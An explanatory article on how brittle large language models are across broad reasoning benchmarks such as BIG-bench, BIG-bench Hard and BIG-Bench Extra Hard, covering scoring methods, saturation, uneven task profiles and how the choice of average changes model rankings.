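# Brittleness of Large Language Models Across Broad Reasoning Benchmarks Such as BIG-bench

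## What BIG-bench is and what brittleness means

BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark) is a public collection of more than 200 tasks for testing large language models. These models, the programs behind chatbots, learn from very large amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. BIG-bench appeared in 2022 as a community effort that included teams from Google and OpenAI. Its tasks cover linguistics, mathematics, common sense, biology, physics, social bias and software development. Three other collections are based on it: BIG-bench Lite, BIG-bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard. A benchmark made of many tasks is called a suite. Each task is a named set of questions, and each question is called an item.

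Most publications summarize a model's results on a benchmark suite as a single aggregate score. A high score suggests broad ability, but a model with a high score can still be brittle. A model is brittle if its success changes a lot after a change that should matter little, such as rewording the question, altering its surface content, running the model again, or switching to a task that needs a similar skill.

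### How a test works

The tester sends the model a prompt, the whole text the model is to continue, and compares its output with an answer key. *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues, 2023) uses the task Boolean Expressions as its illustration. The prompt in this task contains a one-line instruction and an expression such as "not ( ( not not True ) )", for which the correct answer is False.

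Testers often use few-shot prompts, which put a few solved questions before the real one so that the model can pick up the form of the answer. A zero-shot prompt has no solved questions. For *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023) collected BIG-bench records covering prompts with zero, one, two, three and five examples. Scores typically jump with the first example and rise more steadily after that, so a score means little unless the number of examples is reported with it.

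There are two common ways to turn a model's response into a score. One uses the probabilities the model assigns to possible continuations. For multiple-choice tasks, *GLM-130B* (2022), the paper on a bilingual model of that name, describes computing the probability of each option's full text and taking the most probable option as the model's answer, so the model doesn't write anything. This penalizes long options, because each additional word multiplies the total by a number below one. *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026), which draws six subtasks from BIG-bench Hard, therefore adjusts the log of the probability for the option's length.

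The other way is to let the model write a response, then have a program look for the final answer and check that it matches the key exactly. The program may find no answer, which lowers the score even though the failure may have little to do with reasoning. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) reports that this happened on BIG-Bench Extra Hard with 42.9% of the outputs of Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and 58.3% of those of the newer GPT-OSS 20B.

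Free writing also lets a model produce a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning it writes before its answer. Schaeffer and colleagues print an example for the Boolean item that gives the order of operations, labels the inner part A, works out that A is True, and substitutes it back to get "not True", which is False. An answer-only prompt omits these steps. Reasoning models, which developers train to produce long chains of thought, don't need to be shown them.

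Raw scores also depend on how easy it is to guess. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) lists two options for the BIG-bench Hard task Navigate and eleven for Geometric Shapes, so random guessing earns 50% on one and about 9% on the other. This is the chance baseline. The public leaderboard whose protocol *Don't Train It, Write It* follows corrects for it by rescaling each subtask:

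adjusted score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (100 − chance)

An accuracy of 60% then becomes 20 points on Navigate and 56 on Geometric Shapes.

### The suite and its descendants

The tasks have little in common beyond their form. One gives the sentence "Joao Moutinho caught the screen pass in the NFC championship" and asks whether it could be true. It could not: Moutinho is a soccer player, and the rest of the sentence belongs to American football. The item needs a fact about the world and hardly any deduction. The Boolean task is the reverse. Date Understanding sits somewhere between, with questions such as what the date will be a week from today if 2015 begins in 36 hours. *GLM-130B* prints 5 January as the answer, which is a day too early. (Thirty-six hours before the new year is noon on 30 December, and a week after that is 6 January.)

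Papers differ on how many tasks BIG-bench contains. Schaeffer and colleagues report over 200, and *GLM-130B* reports 150. Ye and colleagues kept 134, which split into 313 subtasks, after dropping tasks with fewer than 100 examples and tasks on which every model scored zero. Running every task on each new model takes a lot of compute, so *GLM-130B* used BIG-bench Lite, the official smaller subset, and counted 24 tasks in it. Ye and colleagues, who treat subtasks as tasks, counted 42, and they knew of no published account of how the subset's creators chose them.

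Suzgun and colleagues assembled BIG-bench Hard in 2022 from BIG-bench tasks on which models still trailed people. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the suite excludes tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no scores from human raters, or any scoring other than multiple choice or exact match. It also excludes tasks on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, which left 23 tasks. The suite therefore covers easily scored tasks that the models of 2022 did badly, and it was not designed as a balanced sample of reasoning.

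The number of subtasks in BIG-bench Hard varies by source. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports 27 subtasks and 6,511 items. The extra four come from two tasks, Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects, which each have three sizes. The leaderboard mentioned above averages over 24 subtasks. BIG-bench Hard scores from two publications can therefore cover different sets of questions.

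By 2025 leading models were scoring above 90% on BIG-bench Hard. In *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025) replaced each of its 23 tasks with a harder one from a similar domain. They also objected that eight of the old tasks had just two possible answers, that the average input was only 700 characters, and that some items had shortcuts. For example, Geometric Shapes asks which figure a list of drawing commands produces. The answer was "triangle" whenever the list had three line commands, so a model could count commands without picturing the shape. This is hard to reconcile with the research group Epoch AI's description of BIG-bench Hard problems as crafted to avoid shortcuts. The new Boolean task replaces some of the plain Trues and Falses with sentences that have the same truth value, such as "The capital of Canada is Ottawa."

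### Saturation

BIG-bench Hard has become saturated, meaning that leading models score so high on it that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) gives saturation a measurable definition, under which the top models' scores must be statistically alike and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end.

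Their index takes the best score *s*₁ and the fifth-best *s*₅, divides the gap between them by its standard error to get *R*, and computes exp(−*R*²). A value near 1 means that the gap is small beside the noise. For the standard error they use

√[ *s*₁(1 − *s*₁)/*m* + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)/*m* ]

where *m* is the square root of the number of items, a choice that stops very large benchmarks from dominating. Some invented scores show how it behaves. On a suite of 6,511 items, *m* is about 81. If the best model scores 94% and the fifth 90%, the standard error is 4.3 points and the index 0.41, which counts as moderate. If the fifth scores 92%, the index rises to 0.78, which counts as high.

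Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues examined, 29 reached 0.7 or more on their index. BIG-bench Hard did not, and they list it among the benchmarks that remain unsaturated despite long exposure. They left out BIG-bench itself because it lacked current leaderboard data. Their finding differs from that of Kazemi and colleagues because they measure how far apart the top five scores are, while Kazemi and colleagues look at how close scores are to 100%. The index is also sensitive to its settings. When the full number of items was used instead of its square root, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band, although their ranking hardly changed. The index also relies on leaderboards, many of which lack the newest models. This is a problem for BIG-bench Hard, which had already dropped out of the latest model reports by 2025. The scores above 90% are probably a better guide to current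 leading models.

Scores on BIG-Bench Extra Hard are climbing toward the maximum too. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that an open model with 31 billion parameters answered 74.4% of all items correctly, compared with 19.3% for Gemma 3 27B, its predecessor of similar size. In *General365*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) criticize both BIG-Bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard for repetitive items and offer 365 hand-written problems that need only school-level knowledge. The best of the 26 models they tested, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 62.8% on these problems.

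### Four senses of brittleness

The word covers four separate findings, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

A model may be brittle across task types. Two tasks in BIG-Bench Extra Hard require many steps of deduction. In BoardgameQA, a model must decide whether a statement follows from a set of facts and ranked rules. In Web of Lies, it must work out who is telling the truth, given what people claim about one another. In the results that Kazemi and colleagues published in 2025, the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 scored 75.5% on BoardgameQA and 29.5% on Web of Lies, while OpenAI's o3-mini scored 53.0% and 43.0%. After the correction for guessing, R1 gets 63 points on BoardgameQA and 25 on Web of Lies, while o3-mini gets 30 and 40. Because the two models do better on different tasks, R1's gap can't be explained just by Web of Lies being harder. A task profile, which is a table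 with one score per task, can reveal this unevenness but can't explain it, because two tasks differ in length, format and content all at once.

Such a table doesn't show brittleness across wordings. A model might solve the Boolean item after the instruction "Evaluate the result of a random Boolean expression" but fail it after "Is the following expression true or false?", even though the logic is the same. The standard test would miss this because, as *State of What Art?* (2024) points out, each task in BIG-bench Lite and BIG-bench Hard comes with a single instruction template. Detecting the problem requires testing the same model on the same items under several instructions, which that paper does for 39 tasks, 29 of them from these two suites. Reporting habits can also hide the effect. For its chain-of-thought tests, including the sports and date tasks, the *GLM-130B* team tried two prompt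 formats, each with two settings of the model, and published only the best result for each task, so readers can't tell how much lower the others were.

The content of an item can change while its instruction stays the same. In the triangle example, splitting one side into two shorter lines leaves the drawing and the correct answer unchanged, but the list now has four line commands. A model that traces the lines will be unaffected, but one that learned to identify triangles by counting three lines will get it wrong. A change that preserves the correct answer and the information needed to find it is a meaning-preserving perturbation. Researchers also swap names or numbers and work out the new answer. To detect this third kind of brittleness, they need matched pairs of original and altered items, with a checked answer for each. Liu and colleagues built three variants of every problem in General365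 by altering either the surface story or the constraints. Changing the constraints requires care because it can make a problem harder, and a lower score would not then indicate brittleness.

Finally, the same prompt can produce different answers on different runs, because models usually pick each next word partly at random. *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* reports that Llama-3.1 8B scored 7.9% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard with one try per item, and 21.0% when one correct answer in eight tries was enough. The model was therefore right on some runs and wrong on others for at least 13% of the items. Part of that is luck, because eight blind guesses on a question with three options include the right answer 96% of the time. Only repeated runs with the same prompt and settings can reveal this instability.

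### Brittleness and difficulty

Brittleness is about how much a score moves, so a low score is not in itself a sign of it. In the same test, GPT-OSS 20B scored 19.1% on one try and 20.8% over eight. It failed most items, and failed nearly all of those every time, so the suite was hard for it (or its answers were hard to extract), but its results varied little from run to run. Llama-3.1 8B scored lower on one try and was far less consistent.

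Brittleness still depends partly on accuracy. If a model has probability *p* of answering an item correctly on each run, two independent runs will give one right and one wrong answer with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is 50% when *p* is 0.5 and 9.5% when *p* is 0.95. Items of middling difficulty will therefore look the least stable, and a model that improves will look steadier merely because it gets more items right. Akhtar and colleagues cite parallel work by Ashury-Tahan and colleagues, which found that brittleness shrinks greatly as benchmarks saturate. Comparisons of two models' brittleness are most reliable when their scores are about equal or when the analysis adjusts for the difference.

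## How scores differ from one type of task to another

Anyone who runs a suite already has a score for each task, so producing a task profile takes no extra work. The profiles that Kazemi and colleagues published with BIG-Bench Extra Hard in 2025 are very uneven, partly because of the models and partly because of how the suite's designers made the tasks.

### Building BIG-Bench Extra Hard

Kazemi and colleagues tested each of their 23 replacement tasks on two reference models. If either model scored 70% or more, they made the task harder and retested it until both scored below that. According to *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, the tasks test skills such as tracking objects and time through a long text and learning new rules from examples, and each task has 200 items except Disambiguation QA, which has 120.

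This procedure sets a maximum score for the reference models but no minimum. Suppose they score 20% on the first draft of one task and 85% on the first draft of another. The first task passes unchanged, while the second goes back for revision and may end up at 65%. Both enter the suite, with scores 45 points apart. The finished tasks were therefore all hard for these two models, but to different degrees, which probably explains some of the spread in later score tables.

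### The 2025 scores

OpenAI's o3-mini, run at its high reasoning setting, scored 90.0% on Object Counting but 16.0% on a task that asks for the funniest caption to a cartoon. DeepSeek R1 scored 76.5% on Object Counting but 0.0% on Temporal Sequences, a planning task. Each task has 200 items. A score of zero from a capable model is a reason to check the outputs, since a model that reasons at length can reach its output limit before it answers.

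Comparing two models on the same tasks helps separate a model's weaknesses from the difficulty of the tasks, because a long input or an unreliable answer key affects both. The gains of o3-mini over GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model of 2024, were largest on counting, planning and arithmetic and smallest on humor, sarcasm and causation.

This fits the way developers train reasoning models. They reward the model for final answers that a program can check, and He, Weir and colleagues (2026) note in *RESYN* that this work has largely used mathematics and code. Counting and scheduling problems are similar because a model can solve them by writing out the steps of a procedure. There is no such procedure for picking the funniest caption. The caption task's answer key also records a judgment of taste, so even a model with a good sense of humor would miss many items. The comparison with GPT-4o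 doesn't show how much of the small gain is due to the training and how much to the answer key.

### Training on one skill and testing another

Testing a model before and after training gives better evidence, because little else changes. *SUPERNOVA* (Suvarna, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes two open models with 7 billion parameters, OpenReasoner-7B and OpenThinker-7B, whose developers trained them on mathematics and code. Both improved on their base models by more than 50% on AIME24, a set of competition mathematics problems, but lost up to 8% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard.

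Training on data that leans toward science and mathematics can raise a model's score on broad reasoning tasks while lowering its score on mathematics. The same group trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, on General-Reasoner, a data set of this kind, and counted an item as solved if at least one of eight tries was correct. The model's score on BIG-bench Hard rose from 52.4% to 64.3%, while its score on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, fell from 71.9% to 66.3%.

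They also trained many versions of the model, each on a single task from a pool of 83, and tested each version on a small sample of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. Scores ranged from 13.9% to 21.5%, and several training tasks made the model worse. A training task's similarity to the test questions, in wording or meaning, was a poor predictor of whether it would help. It is therefore risky to infer skills from task names, because two tasks that look alike to a person may have little in common for the model.

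He et al. trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model from 2024, on about 16,000 automatically generated puzzles, and its accuracy on BIG-Bench Extra Hard rose from 11.2% to 14.3%. They compared the trained and original models on each task separately using a paired bootstrap, which resamples the items many times to check whether one model still scores higher. At a 1% threshold, the trained model was better on 6 of the 23 tasks and worse on 1. The differences on the other 16 were not statistically significant.

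One of the smaller model's larger gains, about ten points, came on Causal Understanding, although causation was among the areas where o3-mini gained least. This is evidence against the claim that causal questions resist this kind of training, but the smaller model may just have had more room to improve. He and colleagues also drew some of their puzzle topics from BIG-bench Hard, which may have helped on the tasks that replaced it.

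### General365

The 2026 suite General365 sorts its problems by the kind of difficulty they pose. One problem gives fifteen clues about five strangers lined up by age, including their clothes, shoes and home regions, and asks for the product of all the possible ages of one of them. Liu and colleagues collected problems that a web search would not find and discarded those that leading models solved easily. A program grades the numerical answers and GPT-4.1 grades the rest. People checked 1,460 of the grades and found that 99.6% were right.

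There are eight categories. "Semantic interference" covers problems with misleading details or rules that contradict common sense, "implicit information" covers problems where the solver must discover some of the premises, and "optimal strategy" covers problems that require finding the best of several workable plans. The table gives accuracy in percent for two generations of Google's Gemini and for the chat and thinking versions of DeepSeek-V3.2.

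| Category | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Gemini-3-Pro | DeepSeek-V3.2 chat | DeepSeek-V3.2 thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complex constraints | 50.9 | 65.3 | 40.7 | 57.1 |
| Branching and enumeration | 56.1 | 64.3 | 46.9 | 62.5 |
| Spatial and temporal | 35.9 | 57.6 | 26.1 | 45.1 |
| Recursion and backtracking | 57.6 | 66.8 | 50.3 | 64.9 |
| Semantic interference | 48.1 | 55.7 | 37.1 | 49.2 |
| Implicit information | 48.1 | 68.8 | 29.6 | 52.3 |
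| Optimal strategy | 34.2 | 50.8 | 22.5 | 48.3 |
| Probability and uncertainty | 44.3 | 54.5 | 35.2 | 53.4 |
| Overall | 48.7 | 62.8 | 37.6 | 54.9 |

The gap between the best and worst categories narrowed from 23 points to 18 between the Gemini generations, and from 28 to 20 between the DeepSeek versions. In both cases, accuracy improved least on semantic interference tasks. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max scored slightly lower on these tasks in its thinking version (46.2%) than in the version without long reasoning (47.7%), although its overall accuracy rose by almost nine points. Longer reasoning seems to help models work through problems more than it helps them ignore misleading cues.

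Liu and colleagues name semantic interference and optimal strategy as the main weaknesses, with models scoring about 10 points below their overall accuracy on each. The reported scores support this for optimal strategy. On average, however, the 26 models score only about 5 points below their overall accuracy on semantic interference, and about 10 points below it on spatial and temporal reasoning.

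These scores vary much less by category than those from BIG-Bench Extra Hard vary by task, where two of o3-mini's scores were 74 points apart. The models differ, and so does the way problems are grouped. BIG-bench tasks share no problems with each other, but nearly 70% of the original problems in General365 have two or more category labels, so one wrong answer can lower several category scores at once and make them more similar.

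The items within a BIG-bench task are very similar. Liu and colleagues converted each item into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and plotted the results. The items of BIG-bench Hard and BIG-Bench Extra Hard fell into tight, separate clusters, while those of General365 were spread out. They also paired problems with their nearest neighbors and had Gemini-3-Pro rate the similarity of the reasoning from 0 to 5. The average was 4.71 for BIG-bench Hard, 4.80 for BIG-Bench Extra Hard and 2.16 for General365. In BIG-Bench Extra Hard, 83.5% of the ratings were 5.

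The contrast is partly due to the benchmarks' designs. With 200 items per task, an item's nearest neighbor will nearly always come from the same task, while General365's original problems include no such groups of similar items. One model also did all the rating. Still, the result limits the conclusions a task score can support. Two hundred counting items are close to 200 trials of one kind of problem, so they measure performance on that kind quite precisely but provide little evidence about counting in other settings.

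### The models of 2026

The gaps between task types have narrowed on some tests as scores have risen, but they were still large in several 2026 models. The evidence is indirect because the newer studies use different questions or groupings from the 2025 table.

In *TIDE*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Grok 4.20, Claude Opus 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.4 and Qwen-Plus, all older than the leading models of December 2026, on BIG-bench Hard. The researchers had a language model propose several ways to group the items, instead of using the suite's own task list. It was given the items and their correct answers, but not the tested models' results. They then used a program to choose the grouping that best matched those results, and repeated the process within each group.

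The choice rests mainly on variance. If a model answers a share *p* of a group correctly, the variance of its right and wrong answers is *p*(1 − *p*), and a good split lowers it:

gain = variance of the whole group − weighted average variance of its parts

At 70% accuracy, the variance is 0.21. Splitting the group into two equal halves with accuracies of 95% and 45% lowers the average variance to about 0.15, a gain of 0.06. If both halves stay at 70%, the gain is zero. A second term favors splits that make the models' averages differ more.

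Overall accuracy on BIG-bench Hard ranged from 71.1% for Grok 4.20 to 91.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Each model scored well below its overall accuracy on its weakest groups. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 19.7 points, to about 72%, and GPT-5.4 dropped 32.6 points, to about 41%. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, the drops measured by the same method were only 1.4 to 12.3 points.

A search for weak groups will always find some, if only by chance, so Chen and colleagues built the groups on half of a 3,000-item sample and checked them on the other half. The weak groups ranked similarly in both halves, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96. GPT-5.4's overall score of 73.3% is harder to trust, since leading models had passed 90% on this suite by 2025. The reasoning settings or the way answers were matched may explain the low score, and either could also have enlarged the weak groups.

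Two other 2026 benchmarks also show scores varying by task type, though in less detail. *BrainBench* (2026) consists of 100 commonsense brainteasers in 20 categories. The best of eight leading models scored 80.3%, while the hardest categories averaged 40%. Categories average five questions each, which is too few to say much about any one of them. *GardenBench* (2026) ran eleven suites in the second half of August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 87% on the four text-only suites and 73% on all eleven, which implies about 65% on the other seven. Text-only benchmarks such as BIG-bench Hard cannot measure this gap.

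Gaps between scores on different tests can also close within months. The organization ARC Prize runs a series of reasoning tests in which the solver has to work out unstated rules. ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 use visual puzzles with a few worked examples, and ARC-AGI-3 uses interactive environments. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July the model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 and 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, all at the same reasoning setting. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's figures for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2 and 70.3% on the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3. The gap between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3 was 58 points for Claude Opus 5 and about 25 for GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, so its remaining gap had more to do with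 the setup than with a missing ability.

High scores on older tests can hide large differences between models. *HyperLogic* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on seven existing logic benchmarks, using the same 200 items per benchmark for each model. On five of the seven, the best and worst models were at most 3 points apart. On ZebraLogic, a set of grid puzzles, they scored 100%, 99.5% and 98.5%. On the main set of the paper's own new benchmark, 195 Chinese-language problems, they scored 77.6%, 45.6% and 51.8%.

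Some of that new separation comes from strict scoring. Each problem has almost five sub-questions on average, and a model gets credit only if it answers all of them correctly. When each sub-question is scored separately, GPT-5.6 Sol gets 92.6% and GLM-5.3 gets 67.2%, so the gap narrows from 32 points to about 25. GLM-5.3 also hit its output limit without a readable answer in 99 of 585 runs. Even so, the models' near-identical scores on the older benchmarks poorly predicted how they would compare on longer problems.

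### What a low score can mean

The new logic problems also show how much difficulty alone can change a score. Zhang and colleagues started with 228 short problems written by undergraduates who had studied logic. The seven models they tested scored between 83.9% and 89.8% on these. A group of AI agents then rewrote the problems with more branches, more irrelevant facts and more names for the same things, until the background text averaged about 3,300 Chinese characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by 12 points and GLM-5.3's fell by 42. GLM-5.3 had solved 87.3% of the short problems, so its lower score on the long ones doesn't mean it can't do this kind of logic.

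Between 50% and 64% of each model's errors were lists or counts of possibilities that left out valid cases or included invalid ones. Misread rules accounted for 12% to 26%. Both kinds of error lower accuracy equally, although they call for different remedies. Another language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, classified the errors, so the classification has limits.

Answer format has a similar effect. He et al. noticed that an earlier paper's BIG-bench Hard score for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was too low because the scoring program looked for fixed phrases such as "So the answer is". They told the model to put its answer between markers, showed it an example of the format, and accepted the text of an answer, such as "Alice", where the key had an option letter. These changes raised the same model's score from 62.7% to 70.4%. If models give free-form answers more often on one task than on another, points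 lost this way will look like a difference in skill.

Low scores also need to be compared with a baseline. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a program that always gives the most common answer in each task gets 13.1% of all items right. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct got 11.2%, and it clearly beat the program on only 3 of the 23 tasks. For a model of this size, score differences among the other 20 tasks are weak evidence about reasoning.

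Errors in an answer key can limit every model's score. The three models scored between 84.5% and 86.0% on FOLIO, one of the seven older logic benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit by Brunello and colleagues that found mistakes in 42.5% of FOLIO's logical translations. Correcting the labels shifted measured accuracy by 11 to 23 points. Label errors, rather than equal reasoning ability, may explain why all three models scored near 85%.

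When designers build a test to be hard for particular models, the test favors other models. Suppose models A and B each solve 90% of a large pool of problems, and their failures are unrelated. If a designer keeps only the problems that A fails, A will score zero on the test and B will score about 90%, although the two are equally good. Kazemi and colleagues revised whole tasks instead of selecting individual failures, so the bias in BIG-Bench Extra Hard should be much milder. It still lowers the scores of the two reference models and of any others that tend to fail the same problems. General365 is similarly biased against the leading models that its designers used as a filter.

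Bias can also favor a model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 translate each problem into a formal language, then computed the answer key from those translations. The same two models took the top two places on the main set. If both had misread a problem in the same way, the error could have entered the key and counted as correct. To catch such cases, a human logic expert checked the translations against the original text, including those on which the two models agreed.

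## What is lost when task scores are averaged

Developers usually reduce a model's 23 task scores to one average because 23 numbers are awkward to put in a headline or a leaderboard. The choice of average can change which model ranks higher. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, two common averages rank the same models in different orders.

### Three ways to average

Let a suite have *T* tasks. A model scores *s*ₜ percent on task *t*, which has *n*ₜ items. Then:

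micro average = Σ *n*ₜ*s*ₜ / Σ *n*ₜ

macro average = Σ *s*ₜ / *T*

adjusted harmonic mean = *T* / Σ [1 / (*s*ₜ + 1)]

The micro average is the share of all items that the model gets right, so a task with more items counts for more. The macro average gives every task equal weight. The adjusted harmonic mean uses the reciprocals of the scores, so the lowest scores have the most influence because their reciprocals are largest. Adding 1 to each score keeps the formula working when a score is zero.

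Suppose a model scores 90% on a task with 1,000 items and 30% on a task with 100. Its micro average is 84.5, its macro average is 60 and its adjusted harmonic mean is 46.2.

The macro average also depends on what counts as a task. In BIG-bench Hard, Logical Deduction and Tracking Shuffled Objects have three subtasks each, so together they get 22% of the weight in an average over the 27 subtasks but only 9% in an average over the 23 tasks.

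### DeepSeek R1 on BIG-Bench Extra Hard

The table shows all three averages for five of the models that Kazemi and colleagues tested in 2025. They published the micro averages and the adjusted harmonic means, and the macro averages can be calculated from their task scores. Gemini 2.0 Flash is a general-purpose Google model, and Flash-Lite is its smaller version.

| Model | Micro average | Macro average | Adjusted harmonic mean |
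|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 54.2 | 54.3 | 44.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 34.9 | 35.2 | 6.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23.9 | 24.4 | 9.8 |
| GPT-4o | 22.3 | 22.8 | 6.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 19.7 | 20.2 | 8.0 |

The micro and macro averages nearly agree because all but one of the tasks have 200 items. R1 beats Gemini 2.0 Flash by 11 points on both averages, but it trails by 3 points on the adjusted harmonic mean, where it also scores below Flash-Lite.

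R1 scored higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash on 16 of the 23 tasks, tied on one and scored lower on six, yet its harmonic mean is lower. This is mostly because R1 scored zero on two of those six tasks, Object Properties and Temporal Sequences. The formula adds 1 to each score before taking the reciprocal, so each zero contributes 1. The reciprocals for all 23 tasks sum to 3.37, so these two tasks account for 59% of the total. R1's best task, Time Arithmetic, accounts for 0.4%. Dividing 23 by 3.37 gives R1's published harmonic mean of 6.8.

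If R1 had scored 10% on both of the failed tasks, its adjusted harmonic mean would have more than doubled, to 14.9, but its macro average would have risen by less than one point.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did hardly any better on these two tasks, getting three of 200 items right on Object Properties and one of 200 on Temporal Sequences. If R1 had matched those four correct answers, in a suite of 4,520 items, its adjusted harmonic mean would have been 9.5, closing most of the gap with Gemini's 9.8.

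### For and against the harmonic mean

Kazemi and colleagues made the adjusted harmonic mean their main metric because people use these models for many kinds of problems, and a general reasoner should be competent at all of them. A few excellent scores can raise an ordinary average enough to hide failures elsewhere. R1 failed every item in two tasks and still had a micro average of 34.9, but its adjusted harmonic mean was only 6.8.

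But very different models can get the same low score. R1 scored above 50% on eight tasks, yet a model that scored 5.8% on every task would also get 6.8.

The harmonic mean also rises sharply with small gains on the lowest-scoring tasks and barely changes with large gains on the highest-scoring ones. One more correct answer on Object Properties would have raised R1's figure from 6.8 to 7.6, while correcting all 46 of its mistakes on Time Arithmetic would have raised it by less than 0.01. This makes the figure sensitive to luck when tasks have few items. A model with a true accuracy of 10% has a 12% chance of scoring zero on a 20-item task. Kazemi and colleagues switched to the micro average for this reason in BBEH Mini, a smaller version of the suite with 20 items per task.

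The ranking also depends on the size of the added constant. If it were 5 instead of 1, R1 would get 18.2 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 18.1, and the reversal would disappear, yet nothing about the tasks makes either constant a better choice.

Finally, the scores that affect the average most may be the least related to reasoning. Kazemi and colleagues report that most below-chance scores came from models that ran out of usable output length before answering.

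These objections are strongest when a model has scores near zero. o3-mini's lowest task score was 16.0%, so its adjusted harmonic mean reasonably summarizes its strong but uneven results. For a model like R1, the mean is a poor basis for ranking, though it is a useful sign that the individual task scores need checking.

### When publications use different averages

Google's Gemma 4 shows how easily readers can confuse the averages. Its model card lists 74.4% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard for the 31-billion-parameter model and 19.3% for the older Gemma 3 27B, without labeling the type of average. Google DeepMind's July 2026 technical report labels the same figures as micro averages.

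The older model's scores fit that label. Kazemi and colleagues reported a micro average of 18.8 and an adjusted harmonic mean of 4.9 for Gemma 3 27B. The card's score of 19.3 is close to the micro average and about four times the harmonic mean.

The headline result in the benchmark paper, 44.8% for o3-mini, is an adjusted harmonic mean. The leaderboard site LLM Stats ranks Gemma 4 first with 74.4% and describes the best models as achieving 9.8% to 44.8% "average accuracy", without noting that the 74.4% is a different kind of average. The comparable figure for o3-mini is its micro average of 54.2%, which reduces the newer model's lead from 30 points to 20.

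The macro average and the adjusted harmonic mean can't be converted into each other without the task scores. A model that scored 74.4% on every task would have an adjusted harmonic mean of 75.4. A model that scored 81.5% on 21 tasks and zero on two would have nearly the same macro average but an adjusted harmonic mean of about 10.

Both averages remain in use. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (September 2026) reported the adjusted harmonic mean and called it the official protocol.

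### Correcting for guessing

Averages also combine tasks on which random guessing scores very differently. In BIG-bench Hard, eight of the 23 tasks have two possible answers and another five have at most five. Guessing therefore scores at least 50% on the first group and at least 20% on the second, giving a macro average of about 22% even if it scores zero on the other ten tasks.

Rescaling each score so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score stays at 100 can change how a model's results compare across tasks. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, GPT-4o scored 54.0% on Causal Understanding, where random guessing would score 38.0%, and 61.0% on Movie Recommendation, where it would score 10.0%. Rescaling turns these scores into 26 and 57, which widens the gap from 7 points to 31.

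The correction assumes that a model guesses at random when it can't solve an item, but models often don't. On BoardgameQA, GPT-4o answered "unknown" 82.4% of the time, although that was correct for only a third of the items. When an answer key is unbalanced, always giving the most common answer beats random guessing, so the choice of baseline affects the correction.

Models that give no readable answer can also score below chance. R1 scored 8.0% on Zebra Puzzles, where guessing earns 15.4%, so its corrected score is about −9. It scored below the baseline on four tasks, including this one. The adjusted harmonic mean isn't meaningful for negative scores, so a tester who combined it with the correction for chance would have to set these to zero. R1 would then have five zeros, and its adjusted harmonic mean would fall from 6.8 to about 4.0.

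### The mix of questions

The ranking of two models can depend on the suite's mix of questions, even if the averaging method and each model's accuracy on each subject stay the same. Suppose model A scores 80% on science questions and 60% on arts questions, while model B scores 70% and 72%. If 70% of the questions are science, A averages 74.0% and B averages 70.6%. If only 30% are science, A averages 66.0% and B averages 71.4%.

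*Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) looks for this effect in real data. It draws on BenchHub, a project that pools 839,000 items from 54 benchmarks in ten languages and labels each by subject, required skill and dependence on a particular culture. The paper tests 15 open models on about 33,000 English items. The ranking order of 29.5% of model pairs reversed between science and art and sports. A typical model's best and worst subject rankings were five places apart.

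Models with similar overall accuracy also differed on individual subjects. Among pairs whose overall accuracies were within 5 points of each other, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but accuracy on individual subjects typically differed by 4.70 points.

Some of the swaps are probably noise, since models with similar scores can trade places by chance. A small language model assigned the subject labels and was right on 87.1% of the validation items. Its errors mix the subjects together, which probably makes the models' profiles look more alike than they are.

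The researchers also found that a benchmark's name or purpose does not reliably indicate its content. People use MMLU, MixEval and Chatbot Arena to compare models' general ability, but humanities and social science make up more than half of the first two and only 25.5% of Chatbot Arena. In the Korean counterpart of MMLU, 76.1% of the questions are about science, technology, engineering or mathematics, whereas the English version is weighted toward the humanities and social science. If a model scores lower in Korean, the difference may be due as much to the subjects tested as to the language.

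### Measuring how representative an average is

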